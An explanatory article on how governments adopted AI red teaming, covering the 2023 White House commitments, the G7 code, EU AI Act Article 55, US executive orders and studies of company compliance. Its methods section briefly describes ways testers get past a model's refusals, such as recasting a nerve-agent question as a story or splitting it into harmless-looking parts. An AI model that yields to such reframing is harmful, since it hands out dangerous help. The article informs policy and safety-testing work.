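# Government adoption of AI red teaming in commitments, executive orders and law

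## What is AI red teaming, and what did companies promise governments?

AI red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, usually by acting as an adversary would. A red team tries to get the system to do something its developers do not want it to do, such as explain how to make a weapon, write working malware or produce racist abuse. In July 2023 the US government got seven AI companies to promise to red-team their models. Governments have since written red teaming into presidential orders, an international code of conduct and statutes. The early pledges have no legal force, but they have been in place the longest, and researchers have checked how far the companies kept them.

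### Origins and method

The term "red teaming" comes from the military and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy or intruder and looks for weak points before a real opponent finds them. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and visits to three public exercises to study what happened when AI developers borrowed the idea. They found that red teaming in the military and computer security is mainly a habit of critical thinking. The US Army's 2015 manual on the subject is titled *The Applied Critical Thinking Handbook*. Military and security red teams examine people, routines and circumstances as well as equipment, because failures often arise from how these interact.

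To red team an AI model, organisers usually gather a group of testers, give them access to the model, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and then use the results to fix the model and test later ones. The testers mostly work by prompting, which means typing a request, reading the reply and adjusting the next request. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester may ask again in the form of a short story, or break the question into parts that look harmless. Software can do the same thing at scale. Practitioners who came from older kinds of red teaming often told Singh and colleagues that prompting alone should not be called red teaming, because it leaves out the organisation that built the model and the setting in which people use it. The dispute matters in practice because a company that promises "red teaming" could mean an afternoon of prompting by its own staff or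 months of work by outside weapons experts, and the definition in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 is broad enough to cover both.

Red teaming also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Every model answers the same benchmark questions, so the scores are comparable and anyone with access can repeat the test. A red teamer changes the questions in response to the model's answers, and so can find failures nobody had thought to write a question about. But the result depends on who did the testing, for how long and with what access, and a red team that finds nothing may not have looked hard enough. Both methods are forms of model evaluation, the general term for any systematic measurement of what a model can or will do.

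The White House first backed red teaming as a public event. In May 2023 it announced that leading developers would open their language models to a mass exercise at DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference. The exercise took place that August. Singh and colleagues, some of whom belonged to an organisation that helped host the exercise, thought such events were useful for teaching people how the models fail, but pointed out that the public could only test finished systems and had no say in how companies built them.

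### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Commitment 1 concerns red teaming, by the company itself and by outsiders. For every major public release within scope, the companies promised to develop a detailed red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts in the relevant fields. They also promised to give significant attention to five areas:

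- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to design or acquire a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies also agreed to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures. Under commitment 6, they must publish a report on each significant new release within scope, which should include the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. An outsider should be able to learn from the two commitments together how a company tested and what it found. The one stated exception is that companies need to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is responsible.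 As written, this exception covers safety evaluations but not adversarial testing results, although the two overlap heavily in practice.

A scope clause near the top of the document determines how much of this a company has promised to do. In July, the commitments on particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For that round, the administration issued a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which instead compares a new model with the most advanced model the same company has produced.

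Suppose that overall power could be measured on a single scale, that the industry's best model scores 80, and that one company's best scores 60. The company then releases three models, rated 50, 70 and 90. The July wording covers only the 90, while the September wording also covers the 70. Neither covers the 50, even if it is the cheap version that most customers use. The July wording would therefore have made the pledge nearly empty for a company well behind the leaders, and the September wording gave it some content. The September wording is weaker in one case, because it refers to the best model a company has *produced*. A company with an unreleased model rated 95 could argue that its 90 is out of scope.

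No such scale exists, and neither text explains how to judge overall power. It is also unclear whether "current" means the day of signing or the day of release. If it means the day of signing, the July clause covers more and more models as the technology improves, whereas the day of release would limit it to each new industry-leading model.

The September text is also less demanding in places. Companies need to attend to the five risk areas only where these are relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and a new qualifier makes red teaming subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

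Neither version sets a test result that would require a company to hold back a model, names a tester, defines independence or sets a penalty. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies had accepted some third-party oversight, but nobody had said who would audit them or hold them to account. The White House called the commitments only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

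### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, meant for developers of the most advanced AI systems anywhere in the world. The code is also voluntary, and its first action follows the White House text closely, in places almost word for word. But it lists red teaming as one example among several testing methods. Under the code, organisations should have independent outsiders test their systems, whereas the White House text mentioned only "drawing on" independent experts. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, above all before release.

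The G7 code also lists more risks, adding nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector. Under action 3, developers should publish the results of the red teaming they used to decide whether a system could move beyond development. The code has no scope clauses like the American ones, but phrases such as "as appropriate" give each organisation wide discretion over what applies to it.

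The G7 also promised to find ways to monitor the code, and it gave the task to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects data and develops policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. The resulting questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened in February 2025. In it, organisations describe how they test a system before it leaves development, with red teaming given as the example. They also explain how they use independent outside expertise, if any, and indicate whether their public documents include red-teaming results. They tick a box to confirm that their answers are accurate.

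Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round of reporting (OECD, 2025). According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, many organisations reported red teaming or other adversarial testing, and the larger technology firms described more advanced evaluation. The participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that this could punish honesty and discourage others from taking part.

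*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on specific models, and one took a more model-specific approach. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users of it, and several marked multiple questions as not applicable. A reader can learn from these reports that a company does red teaming, but will have trouble finding out what a red team discovered in a given model or comparing one company's effort with another's.

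A second version of the questionnaire followed in May 2026, with separate tracks for model developers, application developers and deployers. At launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and a preparatory school, according to the OECD (2026). *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how large companies respond to AI risks, finds improvements in the new version but also a basic omission: organisations still do not have to disclose which risks they face or which measure addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risks.

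Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twenty companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firms Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Each promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. A bad enough test result is therefore supposed to stop a release, a consequence that the White House and G7 texts lack. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

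### How far companies kept their word

The most complete check on the American pledges is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), published two years after the first companies signed. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

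The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average is somewhat inflated because four of the 30 indicators concern the labelling of AI-generated audio and images, and companies that make no such models received those points by default.

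The average score on red teaming was 35%. To earn the point for internal red teaming, a company had to distinguish it from external work and show that it covered misuse, societal risks and national security. External red teaming had to be an organised exercise, so a standing reward for people who report bugs did not count. The third red-teaming indicator required companies to cover every risk area in commitment 1. The table shows these three indicators and a related one from commitment 6, on publishing adversarial testing results.

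| Company | Internal red teaming | External red teaming | All risk areas | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| IBM | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No | No |

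Only five of the sixteen companies published results that satisfied the researchers. Amazon said it used human, automated, internal and external red teaming, but did not report what it found.

The study's main limitation is that it scores disclosure, so a "no" in the table does not mean that a company did no red teaming. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but received no credit, because its documents did not show which risks the internal exercises covered or how it had organised the external ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. That excuses companies less for red teaming than for, say, the protection of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), because they had promised to publish their red-teaming procedures. A company that tested an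 in-scope model privately without disclosing it still broke part of its commitment.

Some of the scores are open to question. Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for external red teaming by taking part in the DEF CON exercise of August 2023, although the Stability AI model under review, Stable Diffusion 3.5, came out more than a year later. Amazon missed the point for full risk coverage because the researchers found no evidence of testing for self-replication or tool use. Anthropic received that point for work on national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The stated justification mentions neither self-replication nor tool use, though the researchers elsewhere credit Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a small model well short of the industry frontier at the end of 2024.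 Microsoft could argue that the scope clause in the July wording it had signed did not cover Phi-4.

All this is a reason not to read much into the gap between two companies with neighbouring scores, though it would not make a 35% average good. The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already working in ways that fitted the commitments. An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* relied on the companies' own answers. She questioned the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. She found signs of progress on red teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing and public reporting.

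Later assessments have mostly examined companies' own safety policies and reports rather than the White House pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (July 2025) that only three of seven leading developers reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

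The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a framework is public. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the other twelve against 65 criteria from established risk management and gave them low scores. The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. By July 2026 the larger developers had published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that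 these had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

Companies can also change their own promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several forms of AI governance, rates accountability under the White House and Seoul pledges as failing, partly because companies revise their commitments unilaterally. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks such changes line by line. Anthropic's early policy required it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. Under a later version, Anthropic will delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

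## What did US presidents order, and what remains of it?

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where it uses a power that Congress has granted, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), came three months after the first company pledges. It defined AI red teaming and required developers of the largest models to report test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a narrower order inviting companies to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before other outsiders get access.

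### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Section 3(d) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The word "structured" excludes casual probing of a chatbot, but the order sets no minimum for planning, time or staff. The definition covers anything wrong with the system, including but not limited to weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. "AI system" also broadly includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI, so a red team can examine a model alone or the whole product around it, with its filters and connected tools.

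The testing takes place "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". In computer security, by contrast, a red team commonly attacks without warning the staff responsible for detecting it. An AI developer can give testers access that an ordinary attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without its trained refusals. But a developer who helps run the test also gains some say over what the testers examine. Because of the word "often", outsiders who test a released model without the company's help still count as red-teaming it.

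The second sentence of the definition describes dedicated red teams and adversarial methods as what happens "most often", so neither is required. Its examples of what these teams look for are harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. A security hole and a racist answer both qualify. Read literally, so does any limitation, such as weakness at long division. Without the optional parts, the definition covers any organised testing meant to find something wrong, which includes most software testing.

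A security specialist can object that this uses one name for two jobs. Breaking into a system takes an intruder's skills and an intruder's goal. Discriminatory output often needs no adversary, because an ordinary request can produce output that harms a job applicant. A company could do only the easier job and report that it had red-teamed its model. Michael Feffer and colleagues raised a related problem in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of past exercises and research. They found that red-teaming exercises varied in their purpose, what they tested, their setting and how the results were used. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre.

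There is a reasonable case for the order's broad definition of red teaming. The same trick may get a model to produce both slurs and instructions for making weapons, so separate exercises could miss what the two failures have in common. A definition limited to security would also have let companies skip testing for discrimination, which they had just promised the White House they would do. And the field was changing quickly, which was a reason to leave the details to a standards agency. The definition's breadth mattered less in practice, however, because the order's reporting requirement covered a much shorter list of risks.

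### The duty to report

That duty rested on two other sections of Executive Order 14110. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 270 days to establish guidelines to enable developers to red-team their models. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence.

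The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such a dangerous ability still counts even if safeguards make it refuse to use it.

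Nobody can tell whether a model meets a definition based on dangerous abilities until someone tests the model. The order therefore set interim thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

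A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the general threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so it could cover specialised models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

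Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, and who held the model's weights. They also had to report how their models performed in red teaming based on NIST's guidance, and what they had done about the problems. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red teaming they had conducted on four topics:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
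- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

This list omits discrimination, although the definition of red teaming includes it. It also omits chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and deception, although all three are part of the definition of a dual-use model.

The larger gap is that the order required companies to report test results but largely left them to decide whether to test. The interim rule covered only tests a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with a biological weapon had nothing to report on that risk. A company that searched hard for problems would report more of them than a careless competitor. Even the permanent wording required results from tests based on NIST's guidance without plainly ordering anyone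 to run those tests.

### What NIST and the Commerce Department produced

On 26 July 2024, the day its 270-day deadline expired, NIST released a finished guide, a draft and a piece of software, all related to red teaming.

The finished guide, AI 600-1, accompanies NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and applies it to generative AI. It describes red teaming as a practice that is still developing, and distinguishes four kinds of exercise, carried out by members of the public, by experts, by a mixture of the two, or by people working with AI tools. It says the quality of the results depends on the testers' expertise and background, and advises organisations to analyse findings further before basing decisions on them. This advice on organising an exercise is sensible, but the guide contains no standard test or passing score, so two companies could both follow it and send the government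 results that nobody could compare.

The draft, AI 800-1, came from the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, and dealt with the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It was closer to what the reporting duty required, because it covered how to measure the risk of misuse and how to use red teams to test whether an attacker could get round a model's safeguards. A second draft in January 2025 added more on cyber, chemical and biological risks. NIST was still collecting comments on it when Trump revoked the order.

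The software, Dioptra, is an open-source platform that lets developers attack a machine-learning model under controlled conditions and measure how many more errors the model makes. It is useful for some security testing, but it does not replace having a biologist question a chatbot for weeks.

In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report, including on their safety tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including about red-team results. The public had until 11 October to comment, and Commerce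 had not issued a final rule by the time Biden left office.

### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The revocation removed the instruction behind both the reporting duty and the proposed rule. Three days later Trump told agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with his own policy.

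The government lost its standing claim to see red-teaming results but kept its guidance on how to red-team. Most of what survived had always been voluntary. AI 600-1 was a voluntary guide that remained usable without the order, and anyone who had downloaded Dioptra could keep using it. The government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to new models were also voluntary. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework that AI 600-1 accompanies.

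### Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to the subject in 2026, after models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House abandoned a first draft that would have invited companies to give the government access to their models for 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported industry concern that a window that long could delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks secured a 30-day window and voluntary participation, while others pushed to make participation mandatory.

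Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses that threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, but the decision is the director's. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

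The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company could use the model to look for security flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool.

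The government's window can close well before a model's public release, although many accounts, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe it as the 30 days before that release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 December, the window would open no earlier than 2 August and close when the banks got the model. Section 3 does not provide for a second review before the public launch, even if the company retrains the model during those three months. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered five would still be within the text.

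Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order does not mention red teaming, and its threshold depends only on a benchmark. Agencies with 30 days of access could red-team the model, but the order does not require them to. The table compares the two orders.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
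|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control; discrimination in the definition of red teaming | Cyber capabilities |
| Models covered | Interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Models the NSA director places above a classified threshold |
| Who tests | Mainly developers, with guidance from NIST | Government agencies |
| Compulsion | Developers had to report results | Developers choose whether to give access |
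| Publicity | Public thresholds and guidance; reports went to the government | Classified benchmark and threshold |

Neither order requires anyone to publish test results or lets the government stop a release. Under Biden's order, the government relied on developers' own accounts of how well they had tested. Trump's order has agencies that do not profit from a model's release do the measuring. This is an improvement, but it covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift from AI safety towards AI security, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find problems.

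### How voluntary is it?

Some critics doubt that companies have a free choice. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the NSA can designate a model without its developer's consent, using a benchmark the developer cannot see or contest. Breaking Defense (2026), which reported his remarks, agreed that developers cannot opt out of this step. But the order itself places no duty on a designated company, which can still refuse access, as Koopman also acknowledged. A commentary in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way, because the order invokes no statute that would support it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

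That same month, however, the government used another of its powers, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Forlini reported that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the restrictions on Fable and the limited early release of GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also called the framework voluntary in name only.

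These events show that a company has reason to fear what may happen if it refuses to cooperate, though they came before the framework was ready and so are not evidence of how it works. The pressure comes from export law and the government's willingness to use it, and the order's bar on licensing gives little protection against either.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans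 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the administration would show it only to participating companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents therefore comes from the order, which calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure when the government has access to a model. The main addition is in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three people familiar with the policy as saying that it would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to start with other models. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Early testing would therefore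 matter more for an open-weight model that reached the NSA's threshold than for a model that its developer can switch off.

The administration has said little to justify the secrecy. A White House official told Axios only that the government did not have to broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published cyber test might help attackers. The order already classifies the benchmark for reasons like these, but it does not classify the framework. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a company applies for review or who counts as a trusted partner.

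On 9 September, 28 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accepted that the government might withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that Congress needed these to write laws on frontier AI, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the August preview had largely left out smaller and open-source developers, although according to Forlini some smaller companies attended the meeting. A small developer with no covered model today still needs to know whether its next one will be covered.

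The letter did not bring quick results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the document. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear. Outsiders did not know for certain which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments.

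The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Publishing the framework would not settle this objection. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add delay and expense, but the centres already have the staff and secure buildings, and the benchmark could stay secret.

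## Where is adversarial testing a legal duty?

The clearest legal duty is in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 requires companies to do adversarial testing on the most capable general-purpose models they offer there. Neither American executive order required this. The Act uses "adversarial testing" to mean testing that tries to make a model fail or cause harm, and gives red teaming as an example. American states have mostly treated red teaming as a legal defence or made companies publish accounts of their own testing. A bill in Congress would go further and make the largest developers submit to outside assessment.

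### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(a) covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable general models. They must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements are in tension. The most standardised tests are rarely the newest, because laboratories need time to agree on a protocol and new ways of attacking models appear constantly.

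The evaluation required by Article 55 of the EU AI Act must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so a company can break the law by failing to test. The main weakness of Executive Order 14110 was that it left companies largely free not to test.

Annex XI of the Act requires the provider to document its evaluation strategies and results in a technical file, including the criteria and metrics, and how it looked for the model's limitations. "Where applicable", the file must also describe in detail the measures for internal or external adversarial testing. The provider gives the file on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The Act does not require the provider to publish the file, and Article 55(3) protects the provider's trade secrets.

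Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing or when. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market, through internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. A company could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

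The testing must also aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is narrower than the definition of red teaming in Executive Order 14110, which covered any flaw. A single racist reply would not be a systemic risk, but a tendency to mark down job applicants from a minority might be if hundreds of recruitment products used the model.

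### Which models it covers

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That amount of compute is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110. The model's developer would have had a duty to test it in the EU, but no duty to report it in the United States unless the Commerce Department had changed the order's threshold.

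The EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. It can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities are just as great, so the Act can cover efficient small models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

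### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and the code's Safety and Security chapter gives providers one way to show that they comply with Article 55. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios of how it could come about, test the model, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for this, as with the Seoul commitments.

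The code lists red teaming as one possible method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and experiments on how much a model helps people with a task. But it requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Evaluators must also try to bring out what the model can do, using the same level of skill and resources as the people likely to misuse it. For example, asking a model twenty questions in a chat window is not an adequate test if criminals could connect it to hacking tools and let it run for a week. Signatories must also check whether attackers can get round their safeguards.

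According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code offers outside evaluators access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Access to that version is especially important because a refusal by the public version does not show whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or withholds it. Evaluators must also have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, in proportion to the risk.

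The code makes independent outside evaluation the default, so it is stricter than the Act on this point. A signatory can skip the evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception saves a company from repeating months of work for a minor update. The second is more worrying, because there are few qualified evaluators and a company has some influence over how attractive the job is.

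Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A provider that refuses the code must still test its model. Article 55(2) requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission has suggested that such a provider could compare its measures with the code and explain any gaps. Meta, which refused the code, can therefore choose its own testing methods but must convince the Commission that they are adequate.

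### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

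Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Many of these models will be out of use by then.

No fine or recall under Article 55 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is not long for a regulator to request documents, examine a model and hear the company's defence, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence about how strict the AI Office will be. Without such cases, nobody outside the office knows how much testing it considers enough.

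### Is "state of the art" too vague?

The Act does not define "state of the art". The code's glossary describes it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice, but a company cannot base a testing plan on that description. Suppose one developer pays ten specialists to attack a model for three weeks, while a rival uses software to make a million attempts. The first would have to guess whether it had fallen behind the state of the art, and might learn the answer only when the Commission proposed a fine. The vagueness could also help careless companies, because the Commission has to show that their testing fell short of a standard that nobody has defined precisely.

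The usual argument against writing a fixed testing method into law is that it would soon be obsolete. EU negotiators settled the AI Act's main terms in late 2023, when testing mostly meant typing requests into a chatbot. A law that prescribed that method would now fail to cover models that work for hours with tools and other software, and amending an EU law can take years. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument about American legislation, praising a bill for leaving out detailed technical standards.

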